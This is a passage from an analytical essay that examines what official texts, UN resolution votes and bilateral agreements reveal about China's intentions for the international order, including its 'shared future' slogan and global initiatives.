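European states, the Soviet Union and the United States had already written a version of the principle into the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. When the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe restated it at Istanbul in 1999, it promised both that every state was free to choose or change its alliances and that no state would strengthen its own security at the expense of others. The core principles of the GSI paper include only the second promise. They protect a country's right to choose its social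 system and development path, but they don't mention a right to choose its allies.

Without that right, the principle could bar a country from joining an alliance if a neighbour reasonably felt threatened by it, and perhaps from hosting a foreign radar or missile battery. In 2016 South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence system, THAAD, as protection against North Korea, and Beijing objected that the system's radar could look into China. Applied strictly, indivisible security would have required Seoul to give up this defence against North Korea because of its effect on China.

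The principle would also bind China if it were applied evenly. Vietnam and the Philippines could use it to object to Chinese military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea. But the GSI paper doesn't specify who decides whose concerns are legitimate. The obvious candidate, the UN Security Council, can't rule against China because China has a veto.

These commitments conflict in the case of Ukraine. In a footnote to the 2026 white paper, the government restates its four principles for the war: respect for all countries' sovereignty and territorial integrity, observance of the Charter, serious attention to the "legitimate security concerns of all parties", and support for peace efforts. Russia's stated objection to Ukraine joining NATO rests on the third principle, while Ukraine can appeal to the first two. The GSI paper loosely ranks these principles in a way that favours Ukraine.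 Sovereignty is the "basic premise" of the initiative and the Charter its "primary benchmark", whereas attention to security concerns is only "an important principle". This ranking suggests that Ukraine's sovereignty should come before Russia's security concerns, but Beijing hasn't drawn that conclusion.

Zha Daojiong, a scholar at Peking University, argues for a milder interpretation in *The Chinese Offer of a Global Security Initiative* (2023). Zha searched the archive of People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, for the Chinese phrase. The newspaper first used it about China's own security in June 1954, in connection with Korea. The phrase appeared around sixty times before the end of 1991, sometimes in quotations from Americans and Europeans. In the 2000s, Chinese writers also applied it to energy, food and disease. Zha concludes that the Global Security Initiative mostly repeats old principles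 and invites other countries to talk, without asking them to choose between China and their other security partners.

The long history weakens the suspicion that Beijing simply borrowed the phrase from Moscow in 2022, but it doesn't make the principle harmless. Zha also writes that China, through the GSI, asks the countries of Southeast Asia to treat its security as inseparable from their region's, and concedes that governments usually disagree about whose concerns deserve recognition. Chinese analysts connect the initiative even more directly with China's protection when they write for domestic readers. An article from a leading state think tank, which CSIS translated as *Deep Comprehension of the Global Security Initiative*, has a subtitle about coordinating "our own security and common security".

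### Two conclusions from the 2026 white paper

The June 2026 paper drew two quite different assessments within ten days. Arran Hope of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, argues in *White Paper Promotes New World Order* (2026) that Beijing is building a new order and that its denials are a "red herring". Yu Jie, in Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), describes a plan to redistribute power within the existing order.

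The white paper twice rejects the idea of "setting up a new kitchen", a Chinese image for starting again from scratch. Hope replies that a white paper is mainly meant to persuade, and that this denial describes China's method accurately but misleads readers about its goal. Building new institutions everywhere would be difficult and would alienate the countries whose support China needs, so in Hope's view it makes more sense for Beijing to work through the UN, the BRICS group and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and to change the international order one piece at a time.

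Some of the textual evidence for this is thin. Hope says that the paper repeats China's commitment to "establishing a new global political and economic order". In the paper, that phrase appears in a flattering historical list of ideas that China has put forward since the 1950s, alongside the Mao-era Three Worlds theory. Hope also points to the question of what kind of governance system the world should establish, but someone who only wanted to repair the present system could ask the same question.

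The commentary around the paper supports Hope's case more strongly. Fu Xiaoqiang heads a think tank that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Hope quotes Fu as calling the shift to the proposed system "an historical inevitability". Zhang Ji and Shi Xinyi of Fudan University deny that China wants to subvert the existing order, but say the GGI "transcends" a Western-centric model of governance. Party insiders have described the GGI as a "top-level design" that stands above the other three initiatives, whereas the white paper presents all four as running in parallel. None of these people decides policy, but their remarks show that less cautious wording is also in circulation.

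Yu Jie finds little new in the paper's ideas but considers it important because it puts China's older themes into one framework. Its main propositions, in her summary, are that the world should become more multipolar, that the UN should stay at the centre, and that developing countries should have more influence over the rules. She thinks China wants "normative power", the ability to shape how others think about sovereignty, development and security. The paper contains no major new financial commitments, which fits her view that China won't take over the costs of American leadership.

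Hope and Yu agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both call China the architect of a new global order, and both expect it to work gradually and from inside the UN. They disagree about how far the process would go. Hope thinks it leads to China displacing the United States and the West, while Yu leaves open whether China would ever want to replace the United States as the main provider of security and public goods.

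The white paper can't settle this, because it describes the direction of change Beijing wants but not the end result. Its most reassuring sentence says that the system needs neither to be dismantled and rebuilt "in full" nor replaced "entirely". That rules out complete replacement but allows any change short of it. Yu's interpretation assumes less about Beijing's eventual aims, and the paper's emphasis on the UN supports it. But Hope is right that a government which intended to replace the order slowly could have published the same text.

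### Where the Chinese and English versions differ

A government that described one plan to its own people and another to foreigners might reveal this in its translations. Hope found a small example, where the Chinese version calls the building of a fairer system 一个历史过程, "a historical process", and the English version adds the word "gradual". The addition makes the project sound slower and less threatening.

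The Chinese text that People's Daily (2026) printed on 18 June has several more differences of this kind:

- The Chinese says that humanity's movement from confrontation to cooperation is 历史必然, a "historical inevitability". In English, human society is merely "bound to evolve" in this direction.
- A heading that literally means "planning for all under heaven, scheming for ten thousand generations" (为天下计，为万世谋) becomes "Acting in Global Interest and Planning for the Benefit of Future Generations". Another heading with *tianxia* in it becomes "Demonstrating a Global Vision".
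- The Chinese urges countries to be "strivers and fighters" (奋进者、搏击者). The English asks them to "work hard".
- The footnote on Ukraine speaks in Chinese of countries' "reasonable" (合理) security concerns, and in English of "legitimate" ones.

The translators also consistently avoid "destiny". In the Chinese text, developing countries should become masters of their own *mingyun*. The official English version has "masters of their own future", although "masters of their own destiny" is a common English phrase.

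These changes mostly soften the tone and don't hide a policy. The passages on the UN, on alliances and on dismantling the system make the same claims in both languages, and the translators kept *tianxia* in one place, translating the Party's ancient ideal as "great harmony under Heaven". On Ukraine, the English is even a little more favourable to Russia's complaint, because "legitimate" can imply a right where the Chinese says only that the concern is reasonable. If there is a secret programme, comparing the two versions doesn't expose it. The differences show that Beijing knows which parts of its vocabulary worry foreigners, as the earlier switch from "destiny" to "future" suggested.

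### An "Asia-Pacific community" without destiny

In November 2026 the Chinese wording itself changed. Xi hosted the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States, Russia, Japan and Taiwan, in Shenzhen. The Chinese text of his speech, *聚焦APEC｜习近平在亚太经合组织第三十三次领导人非正式会议上的讲话（全文）* (Xi, 2026), refers throughout to an 亚太共同体, an "Asia-Pacific community", and never uses the word *mingyun*. The title of the official English version, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), includes "Building an Asia-Pacific Community", without "shared future".

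Six years earlier, at the same forum, Xi had applied the full slogan to the region in *Working Together for an Asia-Pacific Community with A Shared Future* (2020). Official usage then varied for a time. When Xi announced in November 2025 that Shenzhen would host the summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave his phrase as "Asia Pacific community" in *President Xi Jinping Announces that China will Host the 33rd APEC* (2025), while China Daily (2025) added "with a shared future". The June 2026 white paper used both forms within a few lines.

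APEC's members adopted the shorter phrase in 2020, in a joint statement that set the goal of an open and peaceful Asia-Pacific community by 2040. Xi proposed his own formulation to the forum that year, but switched to APEC's in 2026, when China was the host. The simplest explanation is that he wanted the United States and Japan to agree, so he chose words they had already accepted.

The rest of the speech was equally mild. Xi asked for solidarity, openness, innovation and inclusive development. The community's "four key pillars" (the translation in Xinhua's *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community*, 2026) are trade, connectivity, innovation and development. He didn't mention hegemonism, alliances or any of the four global initiatives. He offered US$20 million for APEC's work and a research centre on the Asia-Pacific community in Shenzhen, and he told members to consider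 how much cooperation each party was comfortable with (照顾各方舒适度).

The Chinese and English versions again differ slightly, with members of the "big Asia-Pacific family" in one boat in the Chinese and "members of APEC" on the same ship in the English. Xi also asked the members to keep fostering a "sense of community" (共同体意识). This echoes his 2013 instruction to officials about neighbouring countries, so the idea may have remained after the word "destiny" was dropped.

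The cooperative reading predicts that Beijing will drop the slogan where others might object, and this case fits that prediction. Selective revision can also explain the case, because Beijing gave up a phrase but kept its preferred themes. The case is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the Sinocentric reading, in which partners show deference by repeating Beijing's words. But one speech at an economic forum, before an audience that included China's main rival, is weak evidence of how Beijing talks to countries that depend on it.

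### A higher place in the five-year plan

Although the slogan is sometimes less prominent abroad, it moved up in domestic texts, from 60th of 61 places in the Party's recommendations to 24th of 62 in the final five-year plan, according to a comparison by the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two documents are of different kinds. The recommendations are 61 numbered points, some only a paragraph long, and by custom they end with politics, Hong Kong, Taiwan and foreign affairs. The plan has full chapters grouped by subject. The order changed in the same way between the previous recommendations and plan. In the Party's 2020 recommendations, foreign policy and the slogan were in point 59 of 60. In the plan that followed in March 2021, global governance was in chapter 42 of 65, after the Belt and Road chapter, in the part on opening China's economy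 to the world.

So a jump from the end to the middle is normal when recommendations turn into a plan. The slogan still appears earlier in the 2026 plan than global governance did in the 2021 plan, but much of this difference could be due to opening up, which moved from eleventh of fifteen parts in the 2020 recommendations to seventh in those of 2025. Any chapter placed with it would have moved forward too. The slogan's chapter is now near China's trade and investment policy, which may matter to the ministries that carry out the plan. But its new position isn't good evidence that the leadership now cares more about the international order than about the subjects in later chapters, which in such plans usually include defence.

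### Counting words in 12,000 articles

Close reading has an obvious weakness, which is that a reader can find a passage for almost any view. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan tried to get around this with a much larger body of text. For *What Does China Want?*, an article in the journal *International Security* in 2025, they used about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. They concentrated on three phrases:

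- "struggle" (斗争)
- "the East is rising, the West is declining" (东升西降)
- "no intention to replace the United States" (无意取代美国)

Analysts who believe that China wants to dominate often cite the first two. The third is the standard official denial.

Kang, Wong and Chan conclude that China is a status quo power that worries more about the stability of its regime than about changing the world. They say its aims are clear, long-standing and limited, and concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. Most of its territorial concerns are about Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, and they say the rest of the region agrees that these are Chinese. They infer that China doesn't pose the military threat that many in Washington assume, and that a hostile American posture in the Pacific could create needless tension.

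A corpus this large is stronger evidence than two or three quotations. If Chinese leaders constantly told their own officials to prepare for world leadership, a search on this scale should find it. Much of the material was also written for Chinese readers, and a message that is the same at home and abroad is less likely to be a show for foreigners.

The number of articles exaggerates the amount of independent evidence, however. Chinese newspapers have to repeat approved formulations, so a thousand articles with the words "no intention to replace the United States" may reflect one decision by the propaganda authorities. Frequency is also a poor measure of importance, because a single sentence in a congress report outranks a year of newspaper commentary.

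Choosing three phrases also brings back some of the selection problem that the large corpus was meant to remove. "Struggle" is an old Leninist word, and Chinese officials use it about poverty, corruption and pollution as well as foreign pressure. A high share of domestic uses would show that the Party talks mostly about domestic affairs, as most governments do. A state can also sincerely intend not to replace the United States and still want other countries to defer to it, which is what Tsang and Cheung believe about China. The three phrases are a better test of whether China wants to be the next America than of whether a looser Sinocentric order exists. "Core interests", "community of common destiny" and the names of the four initiatives would be more useful search terms for the second question.

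Even a limited aim can lead to a major war. Most governments in the region have a one-China policy of some kind, but accepting or acknowledging Beijing's claim to Taiwan doesn't mean accepting the use of force to enforce it.

Rush Doshi, one of five scholars who criticized the article in a 2026 correspondence, had earlier used Party texts to reach the opposite conclusion. In his book *The Long Game* (2021), he gives the most weight to the most authoritative documents and looks for moments when the leadership revised its general line. Deng Xiaoping had advised China to hide its capabilities and bide its time. In 2009, after the financial crisis had shaken American prestige, Hu Jintao changed the accompanying phrase from "accomplish something" to "actively accomplish something." Doshi connects such revisions with changes in military purchases, trade policy and diplomacy, and argues that China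 has pursued a strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally.

Doshi's method suits a system of formulations better than word counts do, because it can give a changed adverb in a leader's speech more weight than ten thousand repetitions. Doshi also checks the words against China's conduct. But the analyst decides which changes matter, often after learning what China did next, so a reader who expects a long-term strategy can find one in scattered decisions. Neither study is decisive, and much of their disagreement comes from different ways of weighing the texts.

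### What public texts can show about intentions

Public documents are most reliable as evidence of the line that officials have to follow. Two white papers and two concept papers all demand non-interference and reject outside judgment of political systems, so Chinese diplomats will work for these positions, whatever Xi privately thinks. On "universal values", the Party also seems to tell foreigners roughly what it tells its own members. Document No. 9, an internal Party directive of 2013 that later leaked, warned officials against "universal values" and Western constitutional democracy. Ten years later the government rejected "universal values" in a white paper for the whole world.

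The repeated statement that China will never seek hegemony barely helps us choose between the readings. A government that sought hegemony and one that didn't would both deny seeking it, since a denial would not constrain China and an admission would unite other countries against it. A promise would be more informative if it limited what China could do, for instance by accepting a court's judgment on a maritime dispute or by defining core interests in a closed list. None of the four papers contains such a promise.

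Changes in wording can be informative even when single statements aren't. Officials choose these phrases with care, so it would be a warning if Beijing dropped the assurance that it won't dismantle the UN system, or began to describe new subjects as core interests. The record so far is mixed. China spoke of leading the reform of global governance in both white papers, but it repeated the assurance about the UN system in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

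Official texts are least useful for predicting what Beijing would do with power it doesn't yet have. China needs votes at the UN, export markets and the goodwill of its neighbours, so the moderation in these papers may reflect a settled preference or only an awareness of these needs.

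## Evidence from wording and votes at the United Nations

Beijing can publish a white paper on its own, but to get the slogan into a UN resolution it needs other governments to vote for the text, or at least not to object. The UN record therefore shows how hard Beijing pushes its wording, how other states respond, and whether anything changes once the wording is adopted.

### How a national phrase enters a UN text

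One or more states, called sponsors, draft a resolution and can put almost any phrase into it. Other delegations then propose changes line by line, usually in private. The position of a phrase matters because the opening "preambular" paragraphs give background and reasons, while the later "operative" paragraphs ask somebody to do something, such as write a report or set up a working group.

If the sponsors want unanimity, the diplomat who runs the talks often circulates a nearly final text under a "silence procedure". Delegations have until a deadline to object, and silence counts as consent. A single objection "breaks silence" and reopens the talks, so each state has something close to a veto.

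Sponsors who don't need unanimity put the draft to a vote. A delegation that accepts most of a resolution but dislikes one phrase can ask for a separate vote on the paragraph containing it, and a majority is enough to keep the paragraph. Most of the votes on the slogan took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament. The full Assembly then votes again on what the committee has approved. It normally repeats the separate votes too, as the chair explained at a meeting in the 2017 session, according to the United Nations record.

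Delegations may explain their votes, but sponsors may not explain votes on their own proposals, as a committee chair reminded delegates in a 2025 United Nations transcript. At the same meeting, Argentina dissociated itself from all paragraphs, in any resolution, that didn't fit its foreign policy.

After adoption, the phrase becomes "agreed language". Many resolutions come back every year with few changes, and a diplomat can defend last year's wording by saying that everyone has already accepted it. A state that let the phrase pass the first time has to explain why it now objects.

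### The first entries, in 2017

The slogan first appeared in a UN resolution in February 2017, about three weeks after Xi's Geneva speech. The 46-state Commission for Social Development put a version of it into a text on the New Partnership for Africa's Development, an African Union programme, and adopted the text without a vote. In March the Security Council used the phrase when it renewed the UN mission in Afghanistan, and the Human Rights Council used it in resolutions on the right to food and on economic, social and cultural rights. All of these texts had other purposes that most governments supported, so a delegation would have looked petty if it had held up help for Africa or Afghanistan over a few friendly words.

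The First Committee followed in October with two drafts on weapons in outer space. "No first placement of weapons in outer space", a Russian text, encourages states to promise not to be the first to put weapons there. "Further practical measures for the prevention of an arms race in outer space", from China and Russia, calls for negotiations on a treaty. *UN echoes China's concept in resolutions preventing outer space arms race*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported the result as the slogan's first appearance in UN security resolutions.

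The votes were about space weapons, however. The committee approved the first text by 122 to 4, with 48 abstentions, and the second by 121 to 5, with 45 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2017* (2017). This list, kept by a disarmament group, records no separate vote on the slogan. France, Israel, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the second text, according to the news agency Pressenza (2017). India opposed neither text. "No first placement" had won about as many votes the year before, without the slogan, so adding the slogan seems not to have affected its support.

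### Did the phrase disappear after 2017?

UN records indicate that the phrase was still in the space resolutions in November 2018, although some accounts say it was gone by that year. The UN's *First Committee Sends 8 Drafts to General Assembly* summarizes a meeting on 5 November 2018 at which the American and Chinese delegates argued over the phrase. The American delegate complained that China had put its "geopolitical ambitions" into a multilateral document. The Chinese delegate defended the words "shared future for humankind" as an "objective description of outer space" that had nothing to do with China's domestic politics.

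Chinese state media also reported how long the phrase had been in use. In 2020 China Daily wrote that the "No first placement" resolution had contained it since 2017, and CGTN (2022) reported that it had appeared in First Committee resolutions for six consecutive years. State media have an interest in making the phrase look successful, but the voting lists support their count from 2019 onwards.

Two changes may have caused the confusion. The *First Committee Resolutions and Decisions Database*, kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), shows that "Further practical measures" was only a decision in 2018, a short form that normally has no preamble. It was a decision again in 2020, but a full resolution in 2019 and after 2020. The English wording also changed from "mankind" to "humankind", so a search for the 2017 phrase would miss later texts.

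From 2019, opponents forced separate votes. The figures below are for First Committee votes, except the 2020 figure, which is for the full Assembly. Those for 2021 come from the United Nations' *Delegates Approve 5 Draft Resolutions, as First Committee Takes Action*. The rest come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2019* (2019) and the group's lists for 2020, 2024 and 2025.

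| Year | Resolution | To keep the paragraph | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2019** | No first placement | 114 | 42 | 10 |
| **2019** | Further practical measures | 111 | 40 | 12 |
| **2020** | No first placement (Assembly) | 120 | 48 | 8 |
| **2021** | No first placement | 115 | 50 | 7 |
| **2021** | Further practical measures | 112 | 47 | 10 |
| **2024** | Further practical measures | 106 | 50 | 8 |
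| **2025** | No first placement | 110 | 50 | 7 |
| **2025** | Further practical measures | 112 | 49 | 6 |

Reaching Critical Will's lists identify paragraphs only by number, but the 2021 UN summary quotes both paragraphs. The other paragraphs are in the same position or an adjacent one and drew almost the same votes, so they are very probably the same. In 2022 opponents again asked for separate votes, this time on three resolutions, because the phrase now also appeared in one on information technology. According to Beijing Review, the phrase was kept in that resolution too.

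Repeating the phrase in UN resolutions hasn't widened support for it. In the full Assembly, 117 states voted to keep it in the "No first placement" resolution in 2019 and 42 voted against. In 2025, 110 voted to keep it and 51 voted against. Beijing has a dependable majority of the UN's 193 members, but after eight years of agreed language, the states that objected when the separate votes began still object, and a few more have joined them.

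### Voting against the words but not the resolution

The 2021 votes are the most revealing because many states treated the phrase differently from the rest of the text. Only nine states voted against "Further practical measures" as a whole, and 46 abstained. But 47 voted against the paragraph containing the phrase, even though the phrase required no action. Only 19 voted against a paragraph that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report.

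In 2021 France gave the reasons on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its delegate said the phrase "sounds innocuous" but has no connection with the Outer Space Treaty or arms control. Japan objected to "non-consensus language". India, which voted for "No first placement" as a whole, voted against the paragraph because it contained a term "reflecting a particular ideology". China's delegate asked whether the objection was really to China's sponsorship of the draft.

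That suspicion is partly fair, because "shared future" is vague enough that it would probably have drawn no comment if Norway had proposed it. But the objectors were right that the phrase wasn't neutral, since the Party had made it an overall goal of Chinese foreign policy and Chinese media reported each appearance as the world's endorsement of Xi's idea. India's objection is the hardest to dismiss as hostility to the whole project, because India supported the resolution and rejected only the phrase.

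The separate votes have since become less informative. Western governments used to abstain on "Further practical measures" as a whole, but by 2025 they were voting against it, probably in part because Russia, its co-sponsor, had invaded Ukraine. For most of them, a vote against the slogan therefore adds no information beyond their vote on the resolution. That year, 49 states voted against the resolution and 49 against the paragraph.

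The votes in favour never clearly showed support for the slogan. Russia is the main sponsor of "No first placement", and many developing countries have long wanted a treaty against weapons in space. Some of the 110 or so supporters may like the slogan, while others may see no reason to vote against one paragraph of a resolution they support.

### Where one objection was enough

China has kept the phrase in UN texts on outer space despite years of opposition, which is not what the cooperative reading predicts. China behaves differently when a text needs everyone's agreement.

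In June 2020 governments were negotiating a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, and the draft referred to a "shared vision for a common future". Chen reports that Australia, Britain, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States formally objected that these words reflected Chinese political phraseology. China, Russia and others protested against the objection, but the Assembly needed a consensus for the anniversary, and its president looked for a compromise. In the final declaration, adopted in September, member states promised to strengthen global governance "for the common future of present and coming generations".

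The disputed phrase resembled older UN language and differed from China's slogan. *Our Common Future* was the title of the UN-sponsored report that popularized "sustainable development" in 1987, when Xi was a local official in Fujian. But by 2020 Beijing had promoted its slogan so persistently that six governments took ordinary UN wording as a reference to it. The timing also made the phrase harder for India to accept, because Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought a deadly clash on their Himalayan border that month.

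Something similar happened in the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The 2017 resolution on Afghanistan had also welcomed the Belt and Road. When the UN mission there came up for renewal in March 2019, American diplomats refused to repeat the reference and accused China of putting its own political priorities ahead of the Afghans. China insisted on keeping it, and the Council extended the mission for only six months. In September the Council renewed the mandate without mentioning the Belt and Road, and China voted in favour.

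So Beijing insists on its wording where a majority is enough and gives way where one state can block the text. Its choice of "Asia-Pacific community" at APEC, which also works by consensus, fits this pattern. This looks most like ordinary bargaining, in which China will lose some votes to keep the slogan but will not let a resolution fail over it. If China mainly wanted agreement, it would probably have dropped the slogan from the space resolutions too, since 47 states objected to the slogan in 2021 and only nine to the resolution containing it. It would have fought harder over the anniversary declaration if it wanted above all to be seen as the author of common rules.

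### "Mutually beneficial cooperation" and human rights

The words matter more in the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva that can appoint investigators and discuss abuses in particular countries. If the Council put sovereignty and development ahead of individual rights, as Beijing does, it would have less reason to examine how any one government treats its citizens.

China started with a resolution on the contribution of development to human rights, which the Council adopted in June 2017 by 30 votes to 13, with three abstentions. It followed with a more ambitious text, "Promoting mutually beneficial cooperation in the field of human rights", which included a version of the slogan. The Council adopted that text in March 2018 by 28 votes to one, with 17 abstentions.

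The United States cast the only vote against. Its delegate argued that the pleasant language would benefit autocratic states at the expense of the people whose rights they should respect, and that China wanted to glorify its head of state by writing his thoughts into human rights vocabulary. The United States left the Council three months later for other reasons, but opposition grew as European governments that had abstained in 2018 came to oppose the language. When China brought back a resolution with the same title in June 2020, 23 states voted for it, 16 voted against and eight abstained. In March 2021 the result was 26 to 15, with six abstentions.

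The direct effect of the 2018 resolution was modest. In it, the Council asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study how technical assistance and capacity-building could foster "mutually beneficial" cooperation. The resolution created no new limit on investigations. Its defenders can also point out that poor countries often need help more than criticism, for instance to train judges or run prisons decently. But cooperation with a government needs its consent, so this approach may offer little to the victims of a government that doesn't want help.

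### A day for civilizations, and American objections in 2025

Beijing has had more success at the UN with the slogan's themes than with the slogan itself. On 7 June 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal to make 10 June the International Day for Dialogue among Civilizations. More than 80 states co-sponsored the resolution, and it passed without a vote. Chinese diplomats presented it as an expression of the Global Civilization Initiative (GCI).

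Much of the language was older than the initiative, though. In 1998 the Assembly accepted a proposal by Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, to make 2001 the UN Year of Dialogue among Civilizations. China could draw on this agreed language, which few governments had a reason to reject. The day gives Chinese embassies an annual occasion for conferences and exhibitions, and Beijing can cite the UN resolution. But the resolution doesn't oblige any government to stop criticizing another's political system, which is the part of the GCI that would make a practical difference.

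American diplomats were less willing to let such texts pass after Trump returned to office. In March 2025 the United States was one of three states to vote against an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, which 162 states supported. It objected mainly to the resolution's endorsement of the UN's development goals, but also to the phrase "peaceful coexistence", which Beijing uses for its Five Principles. That autumn the United States joined Britain, France and India in requesting the votes on the two space resolutions.

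It's hard to say how much of this was about China, because American opposition had become very broad. "Prevention of an arms race in outer space", a text from Egypt and Sri Lanka, passed without a vote in 2024, but in 2025 the United States demanded one and lost by 174 to two. In December American diplomats told the Assembly that they wanted to move away from "bloated, ideological multilateralism", in a statement reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025). When the United States objects to so much, other governments have less reason to think that any particular phrase is dangerous, and China can more easily present itself as the defender of the UN.

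### Do the words change what UN bodies do?

The wording and votes have two simple interpretations. Beijing may be gradually changing what the UN does by changing what its texts say, or other governments may be accepting some harmless wording from China in return for goodwill.

The space resolutions did have practical results. "Further practical measures" set up a group of government experts on a possible space treaty. In December 2017 the Assembly put off its vote on the resolution because of the group's cost, according to a United Nations summary, and then adopted it later that month. The group met in 2018 and 2019 and ended without an agreed report. It was created by an operative paragraph about treaty negotiations, which China and Russia had wanted for a decade, so it would have met in the same way if the preamble had never mentioned a shared future.

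In August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. That October the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on the report. The result was a victory for the kind of non-interference that the slogan promotes.

But the slogan doesn't explain the result very well. India had voted against the phrase in the First Committee a year earlier on ideological grounds, yet it abstained in the vote on debating Xinjiang. Ukraine, one of the nine states that opposed the Chinese-Russian space text in 2021, also abstained. If states' views of Beijing's vocabulary decided how they vote on scrutiny, both should have supported the debate. More likely reasons are trade, loans, the wish to avoid a quarrel with a great power and a general dislike of resolutions about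 single countries.

The Council also kept investigating other governments over China's objections. The day after the Xinjiang vote, it appointed a special rapporteur to monitor human rights in Russia, by 17 votes to six, with 24 abstentions. In November it set up an investigation into Iran's repression of protesters, by 25 to six, with 16 abstentions. The votes show that China could protect itself, but if a norm of non-interference had taken hold, it should have protected Russia and Iran too.

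This is fairly strong evidence that the phrase has had little effect of its own so far, but it doesn't prove that the phrase is harmless. Norms at the UN can take decades to matter, and a future Council with fewer democracies could cite the texts of 2018, 2020 and 2021 as precedents for replacing investigation with cooperation. The objecting governments evidently think this is possible, since they contest a preambular paragraph every autumn. For now, selective revision at the UN depends more on other tools. China and Russia have pressed the Assembly's budget committee to cut human rights posts, which would leave fewer staff to carry out investigations, regardless of the wording of resolutions.

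## Evidence from agreements with partner governments and from spending

Beijing has more bargaining power when it negotiates with one smaller government at a time than when it needs a majority at the UN. Over the past decade it has used such talks to proclaim a "China–Laos community with a shared future" and similar communities with Cambodia, Pakistan and several other countries. More than ten countries had agreed to one by December 2023, according to a briefing by a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman (*Mao Ning*, 2023). A regional version covers almost all of Africa. These agreements describe in more detail than any UN resolution what members are expected to do.

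### What the partners sign

The entries for Laos and Cambodia combine joint documents with what their leaders told Chinese officials. The other three entries each describe a single text, except that the information about money for Africa comes from Xi's speech at the same summit.

| Partner | Taiwan and other core interests | Global initiatives | Security | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laos, 2023–2025** | Firm support on Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong | Support for the GDI, GSI and GCI | A memorandum on carrying out the GSI | Belt and Road projects, above all the railway |
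| **Cambodia, April 2025** | Support on Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet | Readiness to "fully implement" the same three | Cooperation under the GSI | Over 30 side documents, some on development aid |
| **Pakistan, June 2024** | Support for reunification, and for China on Xinjiang, Tibet, Hong Kong and the South China Sea | Support for the same three | Counterterrorism and protection of Chinese workers | Railway, road and port projects |
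| **Vietnam, December 2023** | Taiwan is part of China; no state-level ties with it | Support, with cooperation to be "studied" | Naval patrols, intelligence and "regime security" | A hospital grant and railway studies |
| **Africa, September 2024** | Support for "all efforts" at reunification | Joint implementation of the same three | Peacekeeping, mediation and counterterrorism | 360 billion yuan over three years |

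Taiwan appears in every row, but not because of the slogan, since most governments accepted some version of "one China" when they opened relations with Beijing. Malaysia's 2025 statement on its own community with China (reproduced in Friends of Socialist China's *Detailed joint statements adopted between China and Vietnam, Malaysia and Cambodia*) refers back to a 1974 communiqué. Partners differ in how far they go beyond this. Malaysia promises not to support calls for Taiwan's independence. The 53 African governments that signed the 2024 declaration support "all efforts by the Chinese government to achieve national reunification", with no exception for force. The Economist counted about 70 countries that had endorsed wording of this kind by the end of 2024.

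In the *Beijing Declaration on Jointly Building an All-Weather China-Africa Community* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China promises in the fourth paragraph to attach no political strings to aid, and the African side makes its commitments on Taiwan, Hong Kong, Xinjiang and Tibet in the fifth. Chinese diplomats see no contradiction, because they treat the one-China principle as the basis of relations and not as a condition of aid, but the distinction makes little difference to a government that wants the aid.

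African governments got some of their own aims into the declaration too. China backs "special arrangements" to give Africa priority in any reform of the Security Council, and both sides demand that Western countries end sanctions on Eritrea, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe. The text also endorses the African Union's development plans at length. Partners filled a vague frame with their own priorities, as the branding reading predicts, although the passage on Taiwan is specific.

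Pakistan gets less in return on Kashmir, the issue it cares about most. In the 2024 statement, Pakistan supports China's position on all of China's territorial questions. China says the dispute over Kashmir, which Pakistan and India both claim, should be settled peacefully under the UN Charter, Security Council resolutions and bilateral agreements. Pakistan likes the mention of the resolutions, but China doesn't endorse its claim. The security passages also largely address Chinese needs. After a suicide bomber killed five Chinese engineers in northern Pakistan that March, Pakistan promised to protect Chinese workers better.

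Another limit is that the GSI gave Cambodia no right to Chinese help in a conflict, which fits China's preference for partnerships over alliances. In April 2025 Cambodia upgraded its community with China to an "all-weather" one, and Xinhua's *China, Cambodia pledge to implement China-proposed global initiatives* (2025) reported that Cambodia wanted to be a "frontrunner" in the GDI. Three months later Cambodian and Thai troops fought across their border. Thailand had also agreed to build a community with China, so Beijing called for calm and took neither side. China continued to reward Cambodia in other ways, and Hun Sen, its former prime minister, continued to support Beijing's positions on Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet, according to the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office (2025).

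### How Hanoi translated "destiny"

Vietnam is the best case for judging how much choice a smaller neighbour has. It is a one-party communist state with close economic ties to China, but it disputes China's claims in the South China Sea. *A Scrutiny of Vietnam's responses to China's Initiative* (Peng, 2026), a thesis from a Taiwanese university, records that China first proposed a bilateral community in 2015 and that Vietnam didn't formally respond until 2023.

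Vietnam agreed to join China's "community of common destiny" during Xi's visit in December 2023, three months after it had upgraded its relations with the United States. Guarascio and Vu write in the Reuters report *China Xi’s promises closer ties with Vietnam in state visit* that diplomats from the two countries had argued over the term for months. The Macau Daily Times' *Xi meets with Pham on second day of visit to shore up ties* calls Vietnam's acceptance a diplomatic concession.

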